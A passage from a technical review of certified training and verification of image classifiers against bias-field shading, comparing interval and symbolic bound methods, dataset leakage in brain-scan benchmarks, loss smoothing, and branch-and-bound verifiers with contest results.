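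On brain scans, RSIP-IBP falls short mainly in verification. At radius 20, its network still classifies 95.3% of the test images correctly, but the verifier fails to prove robustness for about a quarter of those. The reason for the difference is unclear. The brain-scan network is deeper, which makes IBP looser, and the task is easier, so cross-entropy may have kept accuracy high at the expense of the bounds. A larger loss weight might have traded some accuracy for more proofs, but the paper reports different weights only for CIFAR-10.

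RSIP-SSIP also gives somewhat lower accuracy than ordinary training. At radius 40 and a loss weight of 1, accuracy is 6.3 points lower on the medium CIFAR-10 network and 0.4 points lower on brain scans.

### Training time

Henriksen and Lomuscio ran all experiments on a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. They report the average time per epoch, or a range where the average varied with the radius or loss weight. The last column is calculated from their figures.

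| Network | Ordinary | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP | RSIP-SSIP relative to RSIP-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 29 s | 99 s | 138 s | 1.4 times |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 30 s | 97–137 s | 253–273 s | 1.8–2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, large | 31 s | 149 s | 703 s | 4.7 times |
| Brain scans | about 5 s | 59–63 s | 136–145 s | 2.2–2.5 times |

The paper's summary gives the last ratio as 2 to 4.5, which doesn't match the results for the small or large CIFAR-10 network. The summary also says that RSIP-SSIP takes 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary training, which is correct for the medium network but not typical. It takes about 5 times as long on the small network, 23 times on the large one, and 27 to 29 times on brain scans.

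For the large network, the 200 epochs with robust loss take about 39 hours with RSIP-SSIP and 8 hours with RSIP-IBP. For the medium network, they take 14 to 15 hours with RSIP-SSIP and 5 to 8 hours with RSIP-IBP. These times are manageable on a single graphics card, but a wide search over training settings would take a long time.

In theory, RSIP-SSIP needs about 45 passes and RSIP-IBP needs 13, so RSIP-SSIP should take roughly 3.5 times as long. The measured ratio is lower than this on the small network and higher on the large one. Henriksen and Lomuscio suspect that RSIP-SSIP fully occupies the graphics card at a smaller network size than RSIP-IBP does, so its training time starts to rise with network size sooner. The times for ordinary training support this. They are nearly the same for both networks, although the large one has about 80 times as many parameters, so ordinary training probably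 leaves much of the card idle. When ordinary training already keeps the hardware busy, the overhead of RSIP-SSIP over ordinary training could be higher than in these experiments.

RSIP-IBP is fast partly because its accuracy is poor. ROBNET computes no robust loss for misclassified images, so a method whose networks misclassify more training images has fewer bounds to compute. For the same reason, epochs generally became slightly shorter at larger radii.

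The comparison also gives both methods the same number of epochs rather than the same amount of time, so RSIP-IBP could have trained for more epochs in the time RSIP-SSIP used. The closest equal-time comparison is between the small network with RSIP-SSIP, at 138 seconds per epoch, and the large one with RSIP-IBP, at 149 seconds. At radius 40, the small network's certified accuracy is 22.1 points higher and its test accuracy is 27.7 points higher. Spending extra time on symbolic bounds was therefore much more useful here than spending it on a larger network.

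Faster back-substitution would speed up RSIP-SSIP only a little, although Kouvaros and colleagues list the 2023 training methods among those that could benefit from their version. Their version mainly saves work on the inner neurons, whose ranges RSIP-SSIP finds by forward propagation. The backward stage of RSIP-SSIP accounts for only about 10 of the 45 passes.

### A stronger verifier could not reverse the CIFAR-10 result

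Verifying every network with RSIP-SSIP could favour networks trained with the same bounds. A complete verifier, or one that splits the coefficient box, might prove more images safe for the RSIP-IBP networks. VeriNetBF, the 2021 verifier from *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, splits the box, but the 2023 tables contain no results from it.

On CIFAR-10, a better verifier could not change which method has the higher certified accuracy. Certified accuracy cannot exceed test accuracy, and in every CIFAR-10 comparison the RSIP-IBP network's test accuracy is below the RSIP-SSIP network's certified accuracy. On the medium network at radius 40, for example, a perfect verifier could raise RSIP-IBP's certified accuracy from 35.2% to at most 46.3%, compared with 62.9% for RSIP-SSIP.

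The brain-scan results are less conclusive. At radius 40 the same argument holds, since 87.4% is below 96.6%. At radius 20, however, the true robust accuracy of the RSIP-IBP network could be anywhere from 71.2% to 95.3%. The top of that range is above RSIP-SSIP's 94.0%, so much of the gap could come from loose verification.

Attacks would have narrowed this range, and an attack on 16 coefficients would take little computation, but Henriksen and Lomuscio report no attack results. Zhang and colleagues report both the error under attack and the verified error. For their best CIFAR-10 network at 8 steps of pixelwise noise, these were 65.42% and 66.94%, so the true error lies within a range of about 1.5 points.

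### Variation between runs

The paper reports no repeated runs, so the size of random variation is unknown and could be substantial. Zhang and colleagues observed that the results of IBP training vary widely between architectures and random starting weights, so they trained 17 CIFAR-10 architectures and compared the best, median and worst results of each method.

The brain-scan results hint at such variation. The RSIP-SSIP network for radius 20 has a certified accuracy of 94.0%, but the one for radius 40 has 96.6%. A proof over the larger box also covers the smaller one, so the radius-40 network has a certified accuracy of at least 96.6% at radius 20, which is at least 2.6 points higher than that of the network trained for that radius.

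This may be due to chance, or training at a larger radius than the test radius may have a real benefit. Zhang and colleagues deliberately train their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius 10% larger than the test radius, and some of their MNIST networks at twice the test radius. They found that the larger training radius reduced overfitting on MNIST at small radii. Repeating the runs with different random starts would show which explanation is right.

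If random variation amounts to a few points, it could explain the differences at radius 1, but it is very unlikely to explain the gaps of 15 to 52 points at radius 40. RSIP-SSIP also has higher test accuracy and higher certified accuracy in 15 of the paper's 16 matched pairs of networks, counting every combination of radius, loss weight, size and dataset. The exception is brain scans at radius 1. However, a training setting that suits RSIP-IBP badly could affect all the pairs, and repeated runs would not reveal it.

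The experiments show only the value of adding forward symbolic ranges to RSIP-IBP. They don't establish whether interval or symbolic bounds are better for training, since the paper includes no networks trained with pure IBP. Pure IBP would probably have done worse than RSIP-IBP, at least at large radii, because its bounds on bias fields are so loose.

### Problems with the brain-scan data

Flaws in the brain-scan collection make the high scores hard to interpret. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited the collection's second release, from February 2026. They found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set, counting mirrored and rotated copies. They could identify the patient for 917 test images, and 915 of those came from patients who also appeared in the training set.

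Henriksen and Lomuscio used the first release, so the 79% figure does not apply directly to their experiments. But Duong and colleagues cite earlier reports that the first release also has duplicates across its training and test sets. Its test set has 1,311 images, so if the 2023 experiments used this split, RSIP-IBP's lead of 0.6 percentage points at radius 1 is about eight images.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of a copy and found near-identical training images for 28.8% of the 1,600 test images. Removing those test images hardly changed the accuracy of nine kinds of network, but other slices from the same patients remained, so the result is only partly reassuring. Duong and colleagues found that accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower when they kept each patient's images together than when they separated only the duplicates.

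The collection also merges scans from several sources, and the source often indicates the label. Vangala and colleagues distinguished tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 using only file properties such as dimensions and file size. A classifier is not given these properties, but it may use related cues in the pixels, such as the framing of the head or the texture left by resizing. Smooth shading would leave many of these cues intact, which might partly explain how a network can have a certified accuracy of 96.6% at radius 40 while losing almost no test accuracy.

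Both training methods used the same data, so these flaws probably don't explain the 52-point gap between them. But the flaws make 96.6% a poor guide to how often a network would be both correct and provably robust on scans of new patients from another hospital.

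## Do tighter bounds train better networks? Evidence from pixelwise noise

The bias-field experiments favour training with tighter bounds, but in years of results on pixelwise noise, training with loose IBP bounds has usually led to higher certified accuracy than training with tighter symbolic bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio cite this finding, and reply that very loose bounds may still harm training. Later work suggests that which works better depends on the radius, the network and the tuning.

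### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five kinds of bound. To compare tightness, they plotted the share of an ordinarily trained network's test images that each kind of bound certified at each radius, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means tighter bounds. This measure differs from the ratio that Mao and colleagues call tightness. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, with noise of radius 0.3 on the 0-to-1 intensity scale.

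| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Loss has jumps | Loss is highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| RSIP-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ (parallel lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| Pure RSIP (adaptive slopes) | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

The hBox method keeps exact formulas through stable ReLUs but uses IBP's constant bounds for unstable ones. Pure RSIP has the tightest bounds, yet training with it gave a certified accuracy 16.6 percentage points lower than training with IBP. Results on three other image datasets were similar. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 8 steps, IBP reached 29.0% and RSIP-IBP 24.3%, while pure RSIP ran out of memory. In eight comparisons of IBP with RSIP-IBP or pure RSIP on clothing images and digits, RSIP-IBP beat IBP once, by only 0.7 points.

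The RSIP-IBP in this table keeps the backward bound throughout training, as Henriksen and Lomuscio's version appears to. Jovanović and colleagues note that the original version, which gradually moves to the pure IBP bound, often does better than IBP alone.

### Why tight bounds can be hard to train with

If one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, it certifies every image that the looser one does. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that, with a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter bound could never give a lower certified accuracy. The hBox bounds are tighter than IBP's in this sense, but training with them gave a worse result, so gradient descent must have failed to find better weights that exist.

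Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the loss and to its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. They illustrate the jumps with a network that has a single weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the output has a minimum of 1 at x = −1, and IBP finds this value exactly. With the adaptive slope rule, the symbolic lower bound is also 1 when w is at most 0. Just above 0, the rule changes the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1, and the bound becomes w. A tiny increase in w can therefore lower the bound from 1 to almost 0. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so the optimiser cannot use it to detect the drop.

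Parallel lines remove the jump. In this example the lower bound becomes (1 + w²)/2, which changes smoothly but dips to 0.5 at w = 0. The formulas become far more complicated in larger networks. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by shifting the first layer's weights and finding the degree of the polynomials that describe the resulting bounds. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. For three linear layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree is 20,100 with RSIP-IBP and 60,000 with pure RSIP. A function of high degree can still be nearly straight, so these limits show only that the loss could have many poor local minima.

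The comparison of five methods is weak evidence for this explanation, because every method tighter than IBP also has jumps, high sensitivity or both. A further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues isolates the effect of jumps better. They loosened IBP by widening the input range of every ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. Widening by 1 gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. They then made the extra width vary abruptly with the range, which gave strictly tighter bounds but added jumps. Certified accuracy rose slightly to 81.8% with few jumps and fell to 57.0% with the most jumps. Frequent jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, although a few seem harmless.

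The same experiment supports Henriksen and Lomuscio's reply, because it shows that a smooth loss is of little use if the bounds are loose enough. With an extra width of 3, the version without jumps reached only 45.4%, and with 5 it reached 13.4%, barely above the 11.3% of a network whose training had collapsed.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the symbolic bounds. For example, they fixed the lower slope at 1 to stop the adaptive rule from switching, but this introduced a new jump at the point where a ReLU becomes always off and slightly loosened the bounds. None of their modified bounds did better than IBP.

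### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the bounds alone and changed the loss. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable even if L has jumps. In the one-weight example, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope that the optimiser can detect. Too small a σ leaves the jumps almost intact, and too large a σ flattens the minimum that training should find.

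No program can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. PGPE compares the loss at pairs of weights on opposite sides of θ and needs no gradients, but some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards. RGS averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It takes only twice the computation of ordinary certified training and is up to 40 times as fast as PGPE. However, gradients do not capture jumps in the loss, so RGS does not always follow the smoothed loss. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than PGPE's that jumps were the original problem.

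The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network (CNN3) and a deeper one (CNN5). Balauca and colleagues verified all these networks with the same complete verifier, so differences between training methods do not come from the verifier. The smoothed results use RGS, except for CNN3 at 8 steps, which uses PGPE.

| Network and noise | IBP | Pure RSIP | Pure RSIP with smoothing |
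|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3, 2 steps | 37.69% | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| CNN3, 8 steps | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |
| CNN5, 2 steps | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CNN5, 8 steps | 29.12% | not reported | 25.25% |

At 2 steps, smoothing put pure RSIP ahead of IBP on the small network. On the deeper network, pure RSIP was 7.8 points ahead even without smoothing. The paradox therefore does not always hold, even for pixelwise noise. Tight bounds may matter more in deeper networks, because IBP's errors accumulate from layer to layer.

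Even with smoothing, pure RSIP did not overtake IBP on either network at 8 steps. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii make many more ReLUs unstable, so only a strongly constrained network is easy to certify. IBP training imposes such constraints, unlike RSIP training. When they continued training the IBP-trained CNN5 with smoothed RSIP, certified accuracy rose from 29.12% to 29.25%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the same procedure raised it from 87.71% to 88.69%. Tight bounds can therefore improve a network at large radii once IBP has constrained it, though the gain on CIFAR-10 is negligible.

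### Mixing IBP with attacks

The most successful methods for pixelwise noise instead kept IBP but reduced its influence by adding adversarial examples, the harmful images that an attack finds.

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) applies IBP to only part of the perturbation set. An attack first searches the set for an image with a high loss, and IBP then propagates a small box around that image (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). The box's radius is a fraction τ of the full set's radius, so with τ = 0.1 and noise of 8 steps, IBP starts with a radius of 0.8 steps. The resulting loss is not a true upper bound, because the small box leaves out most of the allowed images. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the whole set after training.

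MTL-IBP runs an attack and IBP over the perturbation set and mixes the two losses:

loss = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on the adversarial example).

The attack usually underestimates the worst loss and IBP overestimates it, so a suitable α can bring the mixture closer to the true value. With an IBP loss of 2.0, an adversarial loss of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the mixture is 0.65. Raising α makes the network easier to certify but reduces its accuracy.

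Both methods constrain the network less than pure IBP. Mao and colleagues found that such methods produce better networks than pure IBP training, though with looser IBP bounds, so very tight IBP bounds are not necessary for robustness. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 2 steps, Balauca and colleagues quote certified accuracies of 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 55.99% for IBP on a large network, CNN7. Smoothed RSIP did slightly better than MTL-IBP on CNN5 (54.91% against 53.81%), but RSIP needs too much computation to train CNN7. At 8 steps, MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP on CNN7 shrinks to 0.13 percentage points.

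*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) changes the adversarial part of the mixture. It first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples, then trains a student network on attacked images to match the teacher's class probabilities for the clean versions. The other part of the loss comes from IBP, whose bounds do not involve the teacher. In a common set-up, this gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features. It also achieved the best published certified accuracy on several benchmarks, so progress on pixelwise noise has continued to build on IBP.

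### Older methods with better tuning

Much of the apparent progress since IBP came from comparing well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones. Kaulen and colleagues point out that most papers report a single setting per method, although each method can trade test accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compared each method's Pareto front, which is the set of settings for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

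They gave IBP, RSIP-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 trials on each benchmark, split into three automated searches of 100 trials. Fast, incomplete verifiers guided the searches. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks from the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case.

IBP and RSIP-IBP performed much better than earlier papers had reported. With noise of 2 steps on CIFAR-10, RSIP-IBP gained nearly 6% in test accuracy over the best published results. Kaulen and colleagues found that both methods benefit from shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the robust loss, a practice later papers had dropped. SABR and MTL-IBP still gave the best combinations of accuracies at this noise level.

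At 8 steps, all four methods performed about equally well. IBP and RSIP-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high test accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy had priority. The best settings for RSIP-IBP also changed with the radius. At 2 steps, keeping much of the backward symbolic bound until the end of training helped, whereas at 8 steps, replacing it almost entirely with the IBP bound was essential.

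The absolute scores are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate validation images, every front was worse. The study also leaves open whether tight bounds train better networks, since all four methods rely on IBP and none resembles RSIP-SSIP. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to perturbations more complex than pixelwise noise, which would include bias fields.

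### Training with zonotopes

Forward symbolic methods have had mixed results on pixelwise noise. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) propagates a zonotope through the network during training. The loss combines the ordinary loss at the zonotope's centre with a measure of the zonotope's size, so training pulls all the possible outputs towards the centre. IBP training, by contrast, uses only the gradient at the worst output.

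Koller and colleagues verified every network with a single zonotope pass because they wanted networks that could be certified quickly. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 2 steps, zonotope training gave an average test accuracy of 63.9% and a certified accuracy of 37.8%. IBP gave 46.5% and 36.8%, and SABR gave 54.2% and 40.0%. Zonotope training therefore gave much higher test accuracy than IBP at a similar certified accuracy. On house-number images, however, certified accuracy was 39.6% with zonotope training and 46.9% with IBP. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy with zonotope training was almost zero.

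These comparisons change both the loss and the bounds. Koller and colleagues also ran IBP with their own loss on MNIST, which isolates the effect of the bounds. Certified accuracy was 96.1% with zonotopes and 95.4% with IBP. This is a small gain on an easy task, but it shows that tighter bounds can help without any smoothing.

### Why bias fields might be different

The closest counterpart to the bias-field comparison is pure RSIP against RSIP-IBP, since these also differ only in how they find the inner ranges. Jovanović and colleagues trained both in five settings, all with large radii, and RSIP-IBP had the higher certified accuracy in every one, by 4 to 13 points. Balauca and colleagues trained both without smoothing in four settings. Pure RSIP was ahead in three, by about 1 point or less, and RSIP-IBP was ahead in the fourth, MNIST at radius 0.3. With pixelwise noise, symbolic inner ranges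 therefore tend to lose their advantage as the radius grows, whereas with bias fields their advantage increases.

The small number of coefficients probably accounts for part of this difference. Under pixelwise noise, IBP and symbolic propagation give identical ranges after the first linear layer, because IBP is exact there. Under a brightness shift, the symbolic range is usually already narrower at this layer, because positive and negative weights can cancel. For a filter with 27 random weights of mean zero (3 × 3 pixels in three colours), the symbolic range is on average about a fifth (1/√27) as wide as the IBP range. Every later layer then starts from narrower ranges.

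A low-dimensional input does not remove the problems that Jovanović and colleagues identified. RSIP-SSIP still encloses unstable ReLUs between two lines, so its loss remains highly sensitive and may contain jumps. RSIP-IBP has the same weakness, and RSIP-SSIP may have a smoother loss because its narrower inner ranges leave fewer ReLUs unstable. Smoothing the loss could help further, and doing so with RGS would raise the theoretical number of passes only from 45 to about 90.

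Another explanation is that IBP requires robustness to far more than the bias field. IBP bounds are the same for a brightness shift as for pixelwise noise of equal radius, and for strong fields the resulting box is very large. Suppose a radius of 40 means ε = 0.40. Each pixel of intensity v can then take any value in at least the range from 0.6v to 1.4v, capped at 1. The boxes of two photographs therefore overlap if no pixel differs between them by a factor of more than about 2.3. If the photographs belong to different classes, no network can be robust over both boxes.

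This would explain why the effect of the radius reverses. To be robust to pixelwise noise with a large radius, any network must become insensitive to individual pixels, and IBP training already pushes it that way. Most of that insensitivity is unnecessary for robustness to a smooth field. RSIP-IBP is less restrictive than pure IBP because its final bound depends on the coefficients, but its inner ranges still come from the very large box.

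Theoretical support is limited. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a wide network with one hidden layer reaches zero training error with high probability if the radius is small enough. Above that radius, training may still succeed, but the proof gives no guarantee at any width. The proof also doesn't cover the much deeper networks used in the bias-field experiments.

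The result could also reflect a weakly tuned baseline. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained for 200 epochs without bounds, whereas Kaulen and colleagues considered at most five such epochs. Henriksen and Lomuscio also kept the backward bound throughout training, which was a poor choice for large pixelwise noise but may be reasonable for bias fields. They did keep the ordinary loss active throughout, which later worked well for RSIP-IBP.

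On the medium CIFAR-10 network, the gap between the two methods is 3.5 points at radius 1, 7.2 at radius 5 and 31 at radius 40. An improvement like the 6% that Kaulen and colleagues found could remove most of the first two gaps but would leave most of the third. A neglected baseline may have more room for improvement than one that researchers have refined for years, but RSIP-SSIP had no more tuning than RSIP-IBP and might improve too. Poor tuning therefore seems a plausible explanation for the smaller gaps but an unlikely one for the largest.

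SABR and MTL-IBP would be stronger rivals. SABR would need IBP only on a small part of the coefficient box, where IBP's bounds are much tighter. The published tests of both methods discussed here use pixelwise noise, so the methods' performance on bias fields is unknown.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could vary only the number of perturbation inputs by dividing a greyscale image into square tiles and shifting the brightness of each tile independently by up to ε. A single tile gives a uniform brightness shift, and one tile per pixel gives pixelwise noise. Each pixel has the same range in every case, so pure IBP always computes the same bounds and, apart from random variation, produces the same trained network. Only the true perturbation set and the symbolic bounds change with the number of tiles.

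Researchers could train networks with pure IBP, RSIP-IBP, MTL-IBP and RSIP-SSIP at several tile sizes. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials on validation images, several random starts, and the same complete verifier. With 64 tiles, RSIP-SSIP needs about 141 passes per image, so most of the tile sizes are practical for small networks.

If the IBP-based methods match RSIP-SSIP even with a single tile, the 2023 baseline was poorly tuned. If RSIP-SSIP leads by a wide margin with one tile and the lead shrinks as the tiles get smaller, the coupling between pixels causes the lead. That result would still leave open whether IBP's bounds are merely loose or IBP requires a kind of robustness that good networks lack.

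Researchers could decide between these explanations by attacking the networks trained with RSIP-SSIP, using independent noise in every pixel within the same pixel ranges. If the attack succeeds on most images, pure IBP could never certify those images for these networks, and training with it would have to change what the network computes. If the networks withstand strong attacks, loose bounds are the more likely cause. This last test requires no new training, so researchers could run it for bias fields on Henriksen and Lomuscio's existing networks.

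## Certifying a trained network by splitting the coefficient box

After training, a verifier can use far more computation on each image than a training step could. If one set of bounds fails to prove an image safe, the verifier can use input splitting, which cuts the coefficient box into smaller boxes and bounds the network on each. Input splitting is much more practical with 16 coefficients than with thousands of pixels, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly, so it works well only with fairly tight bounds.

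### Branch and bound

Most verifiers organise the splitting as a branch-and-bound search. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this as a list of subproblems that starts with the whole input set. For a bias field, the verifier repeats these steps:

1. It takes a coefficient box from the list and computes a lower bound on every margin.
2. If all the bounds are positive, it has proved the box safe and discards it.
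3. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample, which is a field in the box that changes the prediction. It can test the field at the centre of the box or run an attack.
4. If it finds none, it cuts the box in two, usually by halving the range of one coefficient, and adds both halves to the list.

An empty list proves that the network is robust on the image, because the discarded boxes together cover every allowed field. A counterexample proves that it is not. If time runs out first, the image remains undecided. ReluVal, a tool by Wang and colleagues, can also continue after finding a counterexample and look for safe parts of the same box. For a bias field, this would show which kinds of shading the network can withstand.

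Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because every neuron's range shrinks and more ReLUs become stable. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting brings the bounds as close as desired to the true range.

The two-pixel network from the discussion of IBP, with its brightness shift a between −0.1 and 0.1, shows the effect. Its true smallest margin is 0.1. Plain IBP gives these bounds:

| Interval for a | IBP lower bound on the margin |
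|---|---|
| Whole interval, width 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Each half, width 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each quarter, width 0.05 | 0.05 |

IBP fails on the whole interval and on both halves, then succeeds on all four quarters, so the proof takes seven evaluations. Merging the first two layers does not reduce this number, because it raises the bound on each half only to 0, and the proof needs a positive bound.

Symbolic propagation certifies the whole interval in one evaluation and needs less computation in total. By the earlier count, one symbolic evaluation with a single coefficient and a single margin takes about five passes through the network, while seven IBP evaluations take about 14.

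### Why splitting cannot replace tight bounds

Cutting the range of each of 16 coefficients into quarters gives 4¹⁶ boxes, or about 4.3 billion. Producing these boxes by repeated halving takes about 8.6 billion evaluations, including those of the larger boxes that fail. At 100,000 boxes per second, a single image would take about a day.

Symbolic bounds take more computation per box than IBP: with 16 coefficients and ten output bounds, they need about 44 passes instead of two. They save time if IBP would need more than 22 times as many boxes. Splitting the ranges of five more coefficients in half multiplies the number of boxes by 32, so symbolic bounds do not have to be much tighter to be worthwhile.

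An experiment in *DEEPSPLIT* shows how strongly the size of the search depends on the bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio verified a small MNIST network against pixelwise noise using both forward and backward symbolic bounds. When they turned off the backward bounds, the number of branches rose from about 8,600 to 1.47 million and the running time rose from 32 seconds to 93 minutes. The verifier also solved three fewer cases.

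Interval bounds can be too loose even with few inputs. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of small five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A single set of interval bounds from a MathWorks library proved none of 40 cases. Star sets, which track linear relations between neurons, proved 19 in less than a second each on average. Splitting would have helped the interval method, but that method would have started from much looser bounds.

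### Choosing where to cut

A verifier rarely needs the full grid of boxes, because it splits only the boxes that remain undecided and can leave the ranges of unimportant coefficients unsplit. If dividing the ranges of three coefficients into quarters is enough, the search ends with 64 boxes after 127 evaluations. According to *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022), earlier verifiers for changes to image features split uniformly, which usually takes more evaluations.

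The simplest adaptive rule splits the widest input range in half. In the coefficient box that Henriksen and Lomuscio use for training, the constant term has 15 times the range of any other coefficient, so this rule would split the constant term's range four times before splitting any other. That is a reasonable start, since the constant term causes most of the change in brightness.

However, range alone can be misleading. The highest term of a third-order field, (i/n)³(j/m)³, has a strong effect only near one corner of the image. Averaged over all pixels, a change in its coefficient alters the multiplier about a sixteenth as much as an equal change in the constant term. Wang and colleagues account for this by combining each input's range with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that input.

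*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* points out that neither an input's range nor its gradient is a good measure of how much looseness it causes. An input may affect the margin strongly but almost linearly, in which case the symbolic bounds are already accurate. The paper's rule favours inputs that have both a wide range and large coefficients in the linear bounds of the unstable ReLUs.

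DEEPSPLIT estimates the benefit of a cut more directly. Suppose that an input has range w and coefficient c in the linear formula for a neuron whose values lie between l and u. Halving the input removes roughly this fraction of the neuron's range:

|c|w / (2(u − l)).

DEEPSPLIT multiplies this fraction by an estimate of how much the neuron loosens the final bound, and sums the results over all neurons. It uses similar estimates to choose which ReLU to split, and these include the split's effect on later layers. Ignoring that effect increased the number of branches about 20-fold in the MNIST experiment.

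A good choice of which coefficient to split reduces the number of boxes, but the worst case is still exponential. If all 16 coefficients contribute equally to the looseness of the bound, an adaptive rule helps little.

### Splitting on ReLU states

With pixelwise noise, halving the range of one pixel out of 3,072 barely changes the bounds. Verifiers for such problems usually split on a ReLU instead. One branch assumes the ReLU's input is at least zero, and the other that it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each branch, so it no longer needs two enclosing lines.

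Symbolic bounds are exact once every ReLU has a fixed state, so this search always finishes in principle. The worst case is 2ᴺ branches for N unstable ReLUs, which is infeasible for a network with 45,000 of them. In practice, the aim is to finish after fixing only a small number.

The altered margin h₂ − 0.5h₁ + h₃ + 0.02, from the discussion of symbolic bounds, shows how the two kinds of split differ. Its true minimum is 0.02, but the adaptive slope rule gives a lower bound of −0.03. The only unstable unit is h₂, which switches on at a = −0.05. Splitting on whether h₂ is on or off makes the bounds exact in both branches and completes the proof in three evaluations.

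Input splitting needs five evaluations. It first halves the interval at a = 0, which certifies the right half but leaves h₂ unstable on the left half. It then splits the left half at −0.05, which makes h₂ stable on both sides of the cut.

Splitting a coefficient narrows the ranges of almost all neurons at once, because every pixel depends on the coefficients. Each part is still an ordinary box, so any bounding method can handle it. A ReLU split instead adds a linear constraint across several coefficients, and the verifier needs a linear-programming solver or a special bounding method to make full use of it. DEEPSPLIT can use both kinds of split, but it allows input splits only up to a set depth, which ensures that it eventually fixes the ReLUs and finishes.

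### VeriNetBF and the verification contests

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* introduced input splitting for bias fields in 2021. Its verifier, VeriNetBF, extends VeriNet with the transform layer and three other features: GPU support, input-domain splitting, and a preliminary round of symbolic interval propagation. The paper reports that VeriNetBF can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the fastMRI collection of scans.

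That is about 28 times as many ReLUs as the largest CIFAR-10 network in the 2023 training experiments had. But these figures measure how large a network the program can process, not how often its proofs succeed.

The 2022 verification contest gives a better idea of success rates. The VeriNet team supplied the contest's bias-field task, which has 72 cases, a radius of ε = 0.06 and a limit of five minutes per case. Müller and colleagues report the 2022 results, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports a second, unscored run of the same task. The table shows how many cases each tool proved safe, followed by how many it found a counterexample for.

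| Verifier | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 / 1 | 68 / 1 |
| VeriNet | 69 / 1 | – |
| NeuralSAT | – | 67 / 1 |
| PyRAT | – | 51 / 1 |
| MN-BaB | 36 / 1 | – |
| Marabou | 27 / 0 | – |
| nnenum | 4 / 0 | 18 / 0 |

Kouvaros and colleagues found that backward propagation alone proves none of these cases at this radius. The best branch-and-bound verifiers prove 69 of the 72, so loose bounds caused nearly all of backward propagation's failures. Splitting accounts for only part of the improvement, since α,β-CROWN also adjusts its ReLU lines by gradient ascent and can add further linear constraints. The contest report does not state whether the leading tools split coefficients or ReLUs on this task.

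Two other entrants in 2022, CGDTest and VeraPak, each had 71 correct proofs and one wrong answer. Together these cover all 72 cases, so both tools apparently returned "safe" every time, even for the case with a counterexample. CGDTest searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

The contest results suggest that splitting would also raise the certified accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks in the 2023 experiments. The medium CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 5 and 5.7% at radius 10. If those radii are percentages, the contest's radius corresponds to 6. The contest used a different network, so its success rate does not apply directly to these networks, but the improvement would probably be considerable.

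However, the contest's coefficient box excludes much of a scanner's normal shading, so these results don't show whether splitting still works on a box large enough to include it.

### Discarding the part already proved

The leading verifiers have since become better at avoiding unnecessary boxes. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a bound that fails to certify a whole box often still certifies part of it. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest.

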